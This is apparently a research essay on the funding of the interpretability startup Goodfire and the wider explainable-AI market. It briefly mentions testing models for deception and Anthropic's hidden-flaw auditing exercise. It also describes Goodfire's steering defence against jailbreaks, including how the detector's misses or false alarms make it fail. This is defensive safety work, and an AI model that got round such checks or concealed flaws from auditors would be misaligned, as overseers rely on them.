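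Interpretability also came up in the ninth idea, a company that automates some kind of work and has to do safety research to succeed. Ho's example was automating the first phone interview with a job applicant. The company would probably have to explain its decisions about applicants, especially to deal with bias. Balsam remembered a similar problem from RippleMatch.

Ho compared AI with finance and cybersecurity to persuade readers that there was money in safety. He guessed that companies would spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. At that rate, every $100 billion spent on AI would include about $5 billion to $9 billion for companies that manage its risks. Ho accepted that most of this money would go toward everyday problems such as bias and unreliable answers, but argued that startups could begin with short-term safety concerns and be well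 placed to work on long-term ones later.

He planned to start an organisation in the new year and to hire from around April. He had evidently decided to found a safety company before he settled on what it would do. This was five months before Scaling Monosemanticity and Golden Gate Claude, so neither can have given him the idea.

Anthropic's smaller result from October 2023 may well have helped Ho choose. In a July 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he called the arrival of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a really big moment for the field. He credited a group led by Lee Sharkey with pioneering them for language models and Anthropic with popularising them. But he said this after a year and a half in the business, when Sharkey worked for him.

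### Hobbhahn's warning

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, replied to Ho's post that Apollo had spent time considering the same choice. He feared that a company could start with good intentions and then drift. For example, it might build a product just to fund its safety research, then move more and more of its best people to the product because it couldn't survive without the sales.

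Hobbhahn's other example was a company that begins by testing the most advanced models, since those are the most likely to be dangerous. Only a few developers make such models, while many more businesses use weaker ones and would pay a lot for tests tailored to their needs. The company would therefore face constant pressure to do work that matters less for safety. Hobbhahn thought investors, status and growth were much more tangible pressures than safety, and that each step away from safety would be easy to rationalise at the time. He still thought profitable safety work was possible, but only with a strong team culture and funders who fully believed in the mission.

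Ho agreed that the business model had to fit the safety goal, and that culture and investors mattered a great deal. His post had already proposed earning money, as far as possible, from the same work that serves the mission. Another reader pointed out that Hobbhahn's worries all amounted to the claim that people do better alignment work when they don't have to think about profit. The reader agreed but thought the claim was useful only to people with another source of money, which most didn't have.

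Hobbhahn's second example applies to interpretability. A bank might pay for a tool that stops its chatbot from inventing answers, whether or not the tool would catch a powerful model deceiving its developers. Ho's remedy works only if these two problems need much the same research, and in 2023 nobody knew whether they did.

In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was making the move itself and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. It had found that demand for its research and testing was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a nonprofit. Its new investors included Juniper Ventures, which had backed Goodfire. Apollo also reserved two board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. One of those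 seats is for when the board grows. Apollo had said publicly in 2023 that it might do this, so the change wasn't really a reversal, and the special seats are a practical answer to Hobbhahn's own objection. But the change supports Ho's argument about scale.

### Why the founders wanted venture capital

Ho had argued in his post that donors' generosity limits how far a nonprofit can grow. A company with venture capital could grow much faster, he wrote, and bring money and people into AI safety that charities didn't reach. He admitted that any one such company would probably fail.

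The grants available at the time support what he said. Goodfire was only months old when it raised its first round, which was nearly half as large as all 24 awards from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call combined.

On The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz remarked that Goodfire could have been a nonprofit. Balsam said one reason for choosing a company was the cost of computing, which he said was also why the seed round was so large. Goodfire planned to spend the next few months on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and then probably move to Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model Meta had just released.

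McGrath explained that most of the cost of training an SAE comes from running the language model to get its activations. Like Google DeepMind, Goodfire therefore saved the activations to disk and reused them. If running the model cost $9,000 and training one SAE cost $1,000, ten experiments that each ran the model again would cost $100,000. Running it once and saving the activations would reduce the total to $19,000 plus storage. But the cost of that one run still grows with the size of the model, and Goodfire wanted to study the largest models available.

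Balsam's other reason was that paying customers would test whether the research worked in practice. McGrath made the same point as a scientist, saying that some techniques make a good paper but fail in practice, and that a company would find out which ones. He held this view from the start, and Google DeepMind's researchers reached a similar one in 2025, after SAEs had disappointed them in practical tests.

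The founders made Goodfire a public benefit corporation, as Ho had recommended in a post he wrote before he had a company. He thought a structure with stronger protection for safety might be better in principle. But OpenAI's nonprofit board had fired Sam Altman the month before the post, and Ho expected the resulting turmoil to make investors wary of anything unusual.

### The round and the planned product

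Deng announced the round in August 2024. The firms that joined Lightspeed were Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures and Bluebirds Capital. Several individuals also invested, including Labenz, who told his listeners that his stake was very small.

The investors had agreed to the deal by about the end of July. Labenz recorded the interview before the announcement, and when he asked whether DeepMind had released any SAEs, McGrath replied that it was doing so as they spoke. That puts the recording close to 31 July, the day Gemma Scope came out. Balsam said in the interview that Goodfire had already raised $7 million, so Gemma Scope came too late to persuade the investors. Goodfire wrote on 17 April 2025 that it was less than a year old, and Contrary Research dates its founding to June 2024. Most of the investors therefore probably committed in June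 or July, within about ten weeks of Anthropic's May paper.

The investors were funding a product that didn't exist yet. Ho told VentureBeat that Goodfire would identify which parts of a model correspond to which concepts, then give developers an interface for finding the parts behind a problem, and let them strengthen or remove those parts. The product would work with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

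This was harder than Golden Gate Claude had made it look. McGrath didn't know exactly how Anthropic had built the demo, but he pointed out that engineers can build a single edit into a model once and serve the result to everyone. In the earlier example with two activations, turning up "dog" by 5 means adding (5, 0) for every user. Goodfire wanted to let each customer turn any feature up or down. If one customer wants more "dog" and another wants less "French", the system has to keep every feature's direction ready and apply a different edit to each customer's text, without slowing the model much. Balsam thought this difficulty was one reason, besides safety, that Anthropic had offered the public only one feature.

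It was also unclear who would pay. Labenz asked which problems customers would want solved and whether they would buy a software licence or a one-off analysis. Balsam answered that there would be dozens of interpretability companies, serving regulators, auditors, developers and the big AI labs, and that Goodfire would supply the foundation for all of them. He didn't name a first customer. Goodfire planned to start by releasing free demonstrations on Llama models so people could start to imagine uses.

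### The backers' reasons

Lightspeed traced its interest to a talk it heard in February 2020 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who then led AI at Tesla. He called neural networks "Software 2.0" because people specify a goal and some examples, and the training process finds the program. Programmers write, test and debug ordinary code in applications called development environments. Lightspeed wanted Goodfire to build the equivalent for neural networks.

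So Lightspeed knew of the gap in the market more than four years before it invested. It attributed the change since then to "recent research results from major AI labs", which suggested that engineers could map a model's "brain" and make surgical changes to it without more training. Lightspeed named no lab, but the wording suggests it meant Anthropic. Axios had reported the May paper under a headline about mapping a language model's brain, and Anthropic had called the edit behind Golden Gate Claude surgical. Both metaphors are common, though, and OpenAI had also published its GPT-4 features by then. Much else had changed since 2020. Most importantly, far more businesses were using language models and running into trouble with them.

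Lightspeed also expected governments to require explanations of what AI systems do, as Ho had predicted in December. This was a hope about future demand, since neither cited a customer who already needed Goodfire's product to comply with a law.

Work-Bench had a more personal reason to invest. In *Announcing Our Investment in Goodfire*, Chesley (2025) wrote that the firm had known Ho for over seven years and had invested in RippleMatch. He mentioned that business customers and researchers kept complaining about black boxes, but he put the relationship first. South Park Commons also knew McGrath, who had been a member while he decided what to do. These two firms might have funded whatever Ho and McGrath chose to build.

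Menlo's case is harder to classify. In *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), Menlo Ventures explained that its seed investment had come from the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic. Anthropic, whose results had done most to make interpretability look investable, was thus also a partner in one of the funds that invested. Menlo recalled reasoning that AI would be everywhere and that people wouldn't be comfortable letting black boxes govern their lives, which is a prediction about customers as much as a concern about safety.

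Two of the backers, Juniper and Mythos, fit the description of mission-motivated investors. Juniper launched its first fund in 2024, so Goodfire was one of its early investments. Juniper's co-founder Griff Bohm writes in MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, a page for researchers who want to start companies, that he has built three businesses, sold two and now "turned to investing in AI Safety". The page gives Goodfire as an example of the companies Juniper supports.

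Juniper invests only in what it calls AI assurance, which includes interpretability, security, audits, testing, insurance and similar services. That range can also attract investors with no special interest in catastrophic risk. DNV, a Norwegian company best known for certifying ships and industrial equipment, said it put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund because the fund matched its own strategy. Juniper's partners may be motivated by the mission, but they also have to convince such investors that assurance will make money.

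Mythos Ventures had more mixed aims. Bloomberg's *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm* (2023) reported that Vishal Maini, a former DeepMind researcher, had founded the firm in 2023 with money from more than four dozen investors. At its launch, Mythos said it was committed to "reducing baseline AI risk" and would consider risk before making any investment. It also sought companies that much more advanced AI wouldn't make obsolete, and its first investments included companies making stone-carving robots and property-valuation software.

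One of Mythos's named backers was Metaplanet, the investment firm of Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round. Tallinn is a major AI safety donor, so a little of Goodfire's seed money probably came from his fortune, through Metaplanet and Mythos. The amount must have been small, because the whole Mythos fund was only twice the size of Goodfire's round, it had other companies to support, and Metaplanet was one of dozens of investors. The money was also an investment rather than a grant, and everyone involved expected shares in return.

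### What prompted the founders and what prompted the investors

Fear of AI risk best explains the founders' decision. Ho gave this reason in December 2023, when he had no company to promote, although he was writing for readers who shared the fear and he hoped to recruit some of them. Balsam gave the same reason to a general technology audience eight months later, and also cited the trouble he'd had with black boxes at work. McGrath, a partial exception, came from a safety team but talked mainly about making interpretability useful and about the scientific adventure.

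There is no sign that safety grants paid for the work of any of the three founders before Goodfire. Commercial investors such as Goldman Sachs had backed RippleMatch, and Google had paid McGrath. Donors may have influenced Ho indirectly, through their long-standing support for people who argued that AI could be catastrophic and for LessWrong, where he looked for colleagues and advice. If so, philanthropy contributed by helping to convince a successful businessman that the problem was worth his time, but the seeding argument is about grants for interpretability research.

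Ho and Balsam would very probably have started a safety company even without those grants. If no method for finding features had existed, they might have chosen another of the eleven ideas. But Anthropic was going to publish such a method anyway, and McGrath would have had an interpretability company in mind whatever Ho and Balsam did.

Investors knew about black boxes long before 2024, and several could have funded interpretability earlier, so something else prompted them to invest. In the discussion *Why Is No One Trying To Align Profit Incentives With Alignment Research?*, probably from 2023, a researcher commented that they had spent three months trying to turn mechanistic interpretability into a business. They had pitched to a venture firm and interviewed at Y Combinator, a well-known programme for new startups. Both said the ideas weren't far enough along.

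The commenter largely agreed with them. Understanding a single-layer model that only sorted inputs into two groups had taken 24 days of concentrated work, and commercial models were vastly more complicated. Potential users thought interpretability would be nice to have, but if a chatbot gave a bad answer, they could usually run it again. The commenter also had no co-founder and wasn't sure they wanted to run a company.

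Within about a year, investors put $7 million into much the same idea. The lab results are an obvious explanation, because they answered the objection that the science wasn't ready. But the second pitch also came from different people. Ho had already built a company with millions of users, and McGrath had started DeepMind's interpretability team. Conjecture's funding in 2022 had shown that investors would sometimes back founders they believed in before the science was ready.

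Without the May and June papers, Ho could probably still have raised a seed round from people who knew him, though likely a smaller one, and Lightspeed would have had a much weaker reason to lead it. Companies had paid for both papers, so without donors' earlier support for some of the researchers, Lightspeed would probably still have invested, at most a few months later.

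## Goodfire's $50 million round and Anthropic's investment, April 2025

Goodfire's second round came eight months after its first and was seven times as large. Most of the money was a commercial bet on well-known researchers who had only just started selling a product. Anthropic invested a small sum, mainly for safety reasons, but its close ties to the lead investor probably made it more important to the round than the amount alone would have.

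Menlo Ventures led the round, which Goodfire announced on 17 April 2025. Lightspeed, Work-Bench and South Park Commons invested again, and B Capital and Wing joined them. Goodfire didn't name Juniper Ventures or Mythos Ventures, the two mission-motivated firms from the seed round, though they may have been among the "other notable investors" in its announcement. Contrary Research puts the company's valuation at $200 million.

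Menlo and The Information both described this as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* repeated The Information's report. Neither Goodfire nor Menlo published the amount Anthropic invested. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts it at $1 million, which is weak evidence for an exact figure. If it is right, Anthropic supplied 2% of the money and got about half a percent of the company. That stake would have been worth roughly $5 million when Goodfire's valuation reached $1.25 billion in February 2026. Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, so it is very unlikely to have invested for the profit.

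### The Anthology Fund

Menlo Ventures and Anthropic launched the Anthology Fund in July 2024, and Goodfire was one of its first investments. Anthropic described it as a $100 million initiative that Menlo finances, so the fund's share of Goodfire's seed round was Menlo's money. Anthropic gives each startup access to its products and research, and $25,000 in credits for its models. In *Powering AI Innovation*, a page for applicants, Menlo also promises regular contact with Anthropic's staff and events with leaders such as Daniela Amodei, the company's president.

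The fund's main purpose was to encourage startups to build on Claude, though they didn't have to. One of its five areas was trust and safety tools, which Menlo wanted to be profitable and able to grow, but neither Menlo nor Anthropic mentioned interpretability. Goodfire's product ran on Meta's Llama models. Goodfire was therefore a slightly odd choice, and someone at Menlo or Anthropic was probably interested in the research itself.

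Menlo first invested in Anthropic in early 2023 and led a larger investment in 2024. Lightspeed, which had led Goodfire's seed round, led Anthropic's $3.5 billion round in March 2025. So by April 2025 the lead investors in both of Goodfire's rounds owned shares in Anthropic. They had good reason to follow its research and could easily ask its staff about Goodfire. No public record shows that they asked, but it would be surprising if Menlo hadn't.

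Anthropic therefore helped create the venture interest that it was also part of. Its papers had made interpretability look like something a startup could sell, its partner ran the fund that helped finance the seed round, and its investment in the Series A was a sign to other investors that experts approved. Several of the backers were not judging the field independently, so the list of them is weaker evidence of demand for interpretability than it first appears.

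Anthropic's investment also meant that money from people concerned about AI safety could reach Goodfire indirectly, because some of Anthropic's early investors, such as Jaan Tallinn, were motivated by its mission. However, they had bought shares in Anthropic rather than made grants.

### Ember

Goodfire was still planning its product when it raised its seed round. On 23 December 2024, it released Ember, which it called the first hosted service for mechanistic interpretability. Goodfire ran two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on its own computers, along with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) it had trained on them. Customers' programs could read or change the models' features over the internet.

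To change a model's behaviour, a customer first had to find the right features. They could search the labels, or give Ember two sets of example chats and have it find the features that best distinguished them. A mode called Auto Steer chose both the features and their strengths from a short description of the behaviour. Contrary Research describes a demonstration in which Goodfire turned down features for celebrities, and the model then described Brad Pitt as "a human who designs and creates things".

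Goodfire was most excited about using Ember against jailbreaks. It made the steering conditional, so that the model changed only when a feature associated with jailbreaks was active. In simplified form, the rule for the activations $\mathbf{x}$ is:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \begin{cases} \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{refuse}} & \text{if } f_{\text{jailbreak}}(\mathbf{x}) > \tau \\ \mathbf{x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

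$f_{\text{jailbreak}}$ is the strength of the jailbreak feature, $\tau$ is a threshold, $\mathbf{d}_{\text{refuse}}$ is the direction of a feature for refusing requests, and $\alpha$ sets how far to turn that feature up. If the threshold is 2, an ordinary question that scores 0.3 goes through unchanged, while a jailbreak that scores 6 triggers the increase in the refusal feature.

This partly avoids the side effects that Anthropic had found in October, because most conversations never trigger the steering. Goodfire tested it on a public set of jailbreak prompts and reported that the model resisted them far better, with no loss of performance or speed. But if the method's detector misses a jailbreak, the model isn't steered, and if it gives a false alarm, the model refuses a harmless request. In Google DeepMind's tests in March 2025, SAE features were worse at detecting harmful prompts than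 a simple linear probe.

Goodfire also used features to classify financial news by sentiment. The classifier used just three features, "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", and was 75% accurate with little tuning. Banks might value such a classifier because a person can easily follow how it reaches its decisions. However, Goodfire's announcement didn't give the accuracy of a simpler method on the same task, so it is hard to tell whether 75% is good.

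Ember was cheap. Before the launch, testers paid $0.18 per million tokens for the smaller Llama model and $0.88 for the larger one, according to Goodfire's *Trial Pricing*. Contrary Research's profile from later in 2025 lists prices of $0.35 and $1.90, and a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. At those later prices, an organisation that used the larger model at the limit all year would have paid about $50,000. Goodfire would have needed a thousand such customers to earn $50 million a year, the amount it raised in April. It could presumably lift the limit for a big customer, but these prices can't explain a valuation of $200 million.

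Goodfire named three early users: Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, and Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which both test AI models for unwanted behaviour. Its partners were using Ember to improve scores on safety tests, study scientific models and check how a model handles personal information. More than 200 researchers had used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon that November. Most of the known early users were studying or testing models, and Rakuten was the only large business named.

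### Reading a DNA model

Goodfire's most impressive work before the round was on Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a nonprofit for biological research. Evo 2 works much like a language model, but it reads and predicts the four letters of DNA (A, C, G and T) instead of text. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained it on 9.3 trillion letters from every domain of life and described it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. Seven of the paper's authors worked at Goodfire.

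Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, published on 20 February 2025, explains how the company trained SAEs on layer 26 of 32 in the smaller version of Evo 2. Goodfire used BatchTopK, a variant of OpenAI's TopK rule. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of tokens, with an average of k per token instead of exactly k for each. With k = 2 and a batch of three tokens, it keeps the six strongest features overall, so one token might get four and another none.

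People can't read DNA the way they read English, so nobody could check the features just by looking at the sequences where they were active. The researchers compared them with existing maps of genomes instead. They looked for features that were much more active in stretches with a known biological element than in stretches without it, and scored the match with a version of a standard measure:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

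Precision, $P$, is the share of the feature's activity that falls on the element, and recall, $R$, is the share of the element that the feature is active on. A feature with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72. A feature that is active everywhere has perfect recall but scores badly on a rare element because its precision is poor.

They found features for genes, several kinds of RNA and the shapes that proteins fold into, although Evo 2 was trained only on DNA. One feature was active on prophages, which are viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. It was also active on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR defence systems as a record of past infections.

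To test whether Evo 2 had just memorised viral sequences, Brixi and colleagues scrambled the stored pieces and ran the model again. The feature was still active. They concluded that Evo 2 associates that part of a CRISPR system with viruses, whatever its exact DNA sequence. This is good evidence against memorisation, but it also means the feature can be active on DNA that doesn't come from a virus.

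In another test, they introduced mutations into thousands of human genes. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so adding or removing a single letter garbles everything after it. One feature was more active after these mutations, and after ones that cut a protein short, than after less harmful changes. The researchers also used features found in human DNA to mark where genes' coding parts begin and end in the woolly mammoth's genome, which Evo 2 had not been trained on. It had presumably been trained on related animals, so this was a fairly easy test.

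Later work by others partly supports these results. Researchers testing prophage-finding tools for the *LAMBDA* benchmark tried the virus feature on their own set of genomes. It worked cleanly on some and was noisy on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, it averaged 0.636, against 0.680 for a neural network classifier built on Evo 2. That is respectable for a feature from an SAE trained without labels, but a more direct method again did better. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAE features were easier to interpret than Evo 2's raw activations in 42 of 55 tests on human DNA.

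In Goodfire's announcement of the round, Arc co-founder Patrick Hsu said Goodfire's tools had helped to extract "novel biological concepts". The published checks couldn't show that, because they compared features with known biology. Eric Ho was more careful in July, when he told Sequoia Capital that the unexplained features might be new biology or might just be ways the model computes.

Evo 2 still strengthened the business case. Anthropic's steering experiments had suggested that customers could often get the same effect as steering by prompting the model. Nobody can give written instructions to a model that reads only DNA, so there are far fewer alternatives to steering it with features. Goodfire had early signs that it could steer Evo 2 to design proteins, but found this considerably harder than steering a language model.

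Philanthropy helped here in a way that the seeding argument doesn't cover. Arc is a nonprofit, so donors who meant to fund biology probably paid for part of the research that Menlo cited as Goodfire's success.

### Who had paid Goodfire's researchers

Menlo put more weight on the team than on Ember. Deedy Das, the Menlo partner who joined Goodfire's board, called it "the best team to solve this problem" and singled out three researchers: McGrath, Nick Cammarata and Lee Sharkey. Donors had supported some of their earlier employers:

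| Researcher | Earlier employer | Who funded it |
|---|---|---|
| Tom McGrath | DeepMind | Google |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Donors at first, including Open Philanthropy, then mostly Microsoft and other investors |
| Lee Sharkey | Conjecture | Mostly commercial investors |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | Mostly donors, including Open Philanthropy |

Cammarata started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah and worked on the Circuits articles. Ho also credits him with inventing automatic interpretation, in which one language model describes what parts of another respond to. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI probably made little difference to this work.

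Sharkey is the strongest link between grants and the round. He co-founded Apollo in 2023, and it ran as a nonprofit until 2026. But Menlo praised him mainly for being the first to use SAEs on language models, which he did at Conjecture in 2022, before Apollo existed. In the Sequoia interview, Ho imprecisely placed that work at Apollo, though Sharkey was there by September 2023, when he and Hoagy Cunningham's group published their better results.

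Donors therefore paid Sharkey for up to two years between his time at two venture-backed companies. Without Apollo, he would probably have joined one of the big AI companies, and Goodfire might have found him harder to hire. Menlo had also backed Goodfire at the seed stage, when Sharkey was still at Apollo, so it was willing to invest without him.

Sharkey was one of the pioneers of SAEs, but by July 2025 his group at Goodfire was already using Menlo's money to look for something better. The group was working on methods that study a model's parameters directly instead of its activations.

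### Amodei's statement and essay

In a statement for the announcement, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black boxes into systems that people can understand and steer. He described this as a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly, and didn't mention customers or returns.

Amodei published "The Urgency of Interpretability" on 24 April, a week after the round, and Reece (2025) quoted it on a personal blog the same day. The essay therefore can't have prompted the investors, although Ho cited it in July to explain why Anthropic had joined them. McGrath had commented on a draft, so Goodfire may have known the argument earlier. The essay is still good evidence of what Amodei thought when Anthropic invested, because he is unlikely to have changed his mind within a week.

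Amodei was willing to bet that interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI might become as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. On those estimates, interpretability would be ready too late, so Anthropic had a reason to also pay people outside the company to work on it. Anthropic had also set a goal of detecting most problems in models by 2027.

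His optimism came mostly from Anthropic's own recent results. Its researchers had begun to trace circuits in language models, following the steps by which one feature leads to another. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped to activate one for Austin. In another exercise, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several other teams looked for it. More than one team found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This research, also paid for with company money, is a more likely prompt for Anthropic's investment than anything donors did that year.

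Amodei also made a commercial argument for interpretability in the essay. He wrote that businesses avoid using AI for some high-stakes decisions because they can't put limits on its mistakes, and that better interpretability could set those limits. As part of this argument, he warned rivals that Anthropic would use interpretability to gain a unique advantage over them.

The investment in Goodfire does not fit that plan well. Goodfire sells tools for models that anyone can download, including models from Anthropic's competitors. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) reports that earlier in April Goodfire had released two free SAEs for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company that wanted to keep the benefits of interpretability to itself would be unlikely to fund such work. Amodei also mentions investing in startups while discussing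 how to speed up the whole field, just before he turns to commercial advantage.

Safety explains Anthropic's investment better than commercial benefit does. A stake of about $1 million was a cheap way to encourage other investors to pay for research that Anthropic wanted done. Anthropic could also gain from the deal, because as a shareholder it would be on good terms with researchers it might otherwise have to compete with, and it might learn from their work on other kinds of models.

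### What Menlo was betting on

Menlo had to make money for its own investors, and Das mostly gave commercial reasons. In Goodfire's announcement, he said the company would help businesses understand and control their AI. He told Fast Company, in *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI*, that companies couldn't deploy today's models for some sensitive uses in law and finance because nobody understood the models' decisions. On Menlo's site, he asked whether readers would be comfortable on a plane if they didn't know how its autopilot behaved. Like Menlo's reasoning at the seed stage, this combined safety with a forecast of demand.

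Goodfire had some evidence of demand. It was earning money by sending teams to help clients with their models, and Ho told Fast Company that Fortune 500 companies were asking for help, though he didn't name them or give sales figures. Menlo pointed out that Ho's previous company had reached more than $10 million in annual revenue, so the firm could expect him to find customers once the technology worked.

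Goodfire's conduct suggests a safety motive a little more strongly than Menlo's does. According to its *Our approach to safety*, Goodfire removed features linked to dangerous content before releasing Ember and let safety researchers apply to study them. Anthropic's experiment with the scam email feature had shown why removing such features mattered. A company that cared only about sales might have taken the same precaution to protect its reputation, but it would have had less reason to release its SAEs for free, as Goodfire did.

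If Anthropic did invest $1 million, the other $49 million came from investors for whom safety was at most part of the reason to invest. Menlo would probably still have led a similar round without donors' earlier support for Sharkey and for some of Anthropic's researchers, but Anthropic's research would have been much harder to replace than that support.

Neither investment depended on Ember already working well. Ho told Fast Company that intervening in a model's thinking was still "crude". In July, he said Goodfire still hadn't worked out how to edit a model precisely without unintended side effects, a capability close to the one it had promised its seed investors a year earlier.

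## Other startups, and the older market for explainable AI

Governments and businesses paid for explanations of AI decisions years before investors funded Goodfire. Most of that money went to methods that explain a decision without examining how the model works internally, because that was roughly what customers needed. The startups that promised to explain models' internal workings mostly raised money after Anthropic's May 2024 paper, and one lead investor gave Anthropic's research as a reason. Leap Labs is the only one of these startups that clearly grew out of safety grants, and it later changed businesses.

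### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

Researchers were using the abbreviation XAI, for explainable AI, by 2004. According to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it became popular after DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted it. DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the site for the programme's software.

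The programme was for people who have to act on an AI system's advice. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the example of an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software recommended certain activity for further investigation. DARPA paid eleven teams to build systems that could explain themselves and another team to study the psychology of explanation.

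A team led by the research company Charles River Analytics got close to $8 million over four years (Daigle, 2017, *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*). Oregon State University announced a $6.5 million award. Together, these two awards were worth about as much as all 24 from Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. If the other nine development teams got similar amounts, DARPA spent around $80 million on all eleven.

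Some of the research was close to mechanistic interpretability. A team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons in an image network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system's explanation for identifying a bicycle could list those parts. Charles River's team looked for a network's internal representations of concepts that people had chosen, then added or removed the concepts to measure their effect. David Bau, who later received grants from Open Philanthropy, did similar research as a doctoral student at MIT, partly funded by the DARPA programme. The US government was therefore funding research into the inside of neural networks several years before Open Philanthropy asked for such work by name.

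But DARPA judged the results by how much they helped users. In Charles River's main study, described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), people played a small StarCraft II game alone, then with an AI helper, and then with a helper whose behaviour was explained to them. The researchers found that people started with "impressively wrong mental models" of the AI, and those who understood it better worked with it better. By that standard, an explanation could succeed while leaving out most of what the network computed, even though a developer would need to know more to repair the network.

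### Saliency maps and surrogate models

A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered most to the output. For an image, a simple version measures how much the output $f$ changes when each pixel $x_i$ changes slightly:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A pixel that affects the "dog" score ten times as much as its neighbour appears ten times as bright on the map. The bright area might cover the dog's face, but the map doesn't show whether the score depended on ears, fur or something no person would think of.

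A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published the best-known method, LIME, in 2016. It explains one decision at a time by making many altered copies of the input and running the black box $f$ on each copy $\mathbf{z}$. It then looks for the simple model $g$ that comes closest to the same outputs:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{\mathbf{z}} \pi(\mathbf{z})\,\big(f(\mathbf{z}) - g(\mathbf{z})\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

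The weight $\pi(\mathbf{z})$ is larger for copies that resemble the original input, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complicated surrogates.

Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 for a message that contains both "free" and "prize", and 0 for anything else. To explain why it flagged "free prize", LIME tries the message with both words, with each word alone and with neither. Only the full message gets a 1. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear surrogate is:

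$$g = -0.25 + 0.5 \times \text{free} + 0.5 \times \text{prize}$$

Here "free" and "prize" are 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't. The surrogate gives 0.75 for the full message and 0.25 for either word alone. It correctly shows that both words matter, but it suggests that each contributes half the effect, when neither has any effect alone. Any other filter with the same four outputs would get the same explanation, whatever it computes inside. DARPA's programme manager acknowledged this limit to AFCEA, a military communications association, saying that a surrogate may not be the exact algorithm in the black box.

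A mechanistic researcher would look inside the filter to find a feature for "free", another for "prize" and the step that combines them, then switch one of these off to test the explanation. This takes far more work and requires access to the filter's parameters, but if it succeeds, the researcher knows which part to edit.

Saliency maps are calculated using a network's internals, but they can change surprisingly little when those internals change. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues, mostly at Google, found that some popular kinds of map looked much the same after the researchers replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones. Adebayo later co-founded Guide Labs.

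### Selling explanations to businesses

Fiddler, which started in 2018, sells software that monitors companies' AI systems and helps explain their decisions. Parsers VC, a database of startup funding, lists Fiddler rounds of $10.2 million in September 2019 and $32 million in June 2021. By January 2026 Fiddler had raised $100 million, according to Pulse 2.0's *Fiddler*, and was marketing itself mainly as a way to control and secure AI agents. Two competitors, Arthur and Arize, raised $42 million and $38 million in September 2022. The next month, the German startup QuantPi raised €2.5 million to check the quality of AI systems in finance, driving and health (Müller, 2022, *Successful funding round for QuantPi*).

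Regulation was one source of this demand. Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were denied credit. A lender can usually comply by naming the main factors, such as high debts or a short credit history. Many credit models use inputs that people already understand, so a lender can reasonably explain a decision by pointing to the inputs behind it, and a surrogate can often supply that explanation.

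The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires transparency for high-risk AI systems, as Contrary Research notes in its case for Goodfire's market. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, though a company can explain a system's role in a decision without decoding the network. The Act may have made investors more confident about demand, but it doesn't explain the timing of their investments, because the European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, more than three years before it came into force.

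So for years customers could buy an explanation that would probably satisfy a regulator, and a surrogate could provide one even if they couldn't see the model's parameters. A startup offering to decode the network would have been selling a slower, more expensive method that before 2023 worked only on small models or parts of larger ones.

Chatbots made the older methods less useful. A list of important words in the prompt does little to explain why a model invented a court case, and the concept a customer worries about, such as deception, isn't one of the inputs. Businesses wanted to fix the model as well as explain it, which was central to Lightspeed's case for investing in Goodfire.

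Lightspeed invested in Fiddler's 2019 round, so it believed there was demand for explanations five years before it led Goodfire's round. That demand alone had evidently not interested it in mechanistic interpretability, or it had found no company to back.

### Leap Labs and its grants

Jessica Rumbelow founded Leap Labs in 2023. While building AI systems for pathology in 2019, she began to wonder what they had learned, and existing interpretability methods disappointed her. Later, on the MATS mentoring programme, she studied glitch tokens, which are odd strings of text that make a language model behave strangely. Leap Labs says this work attracted wide interest.

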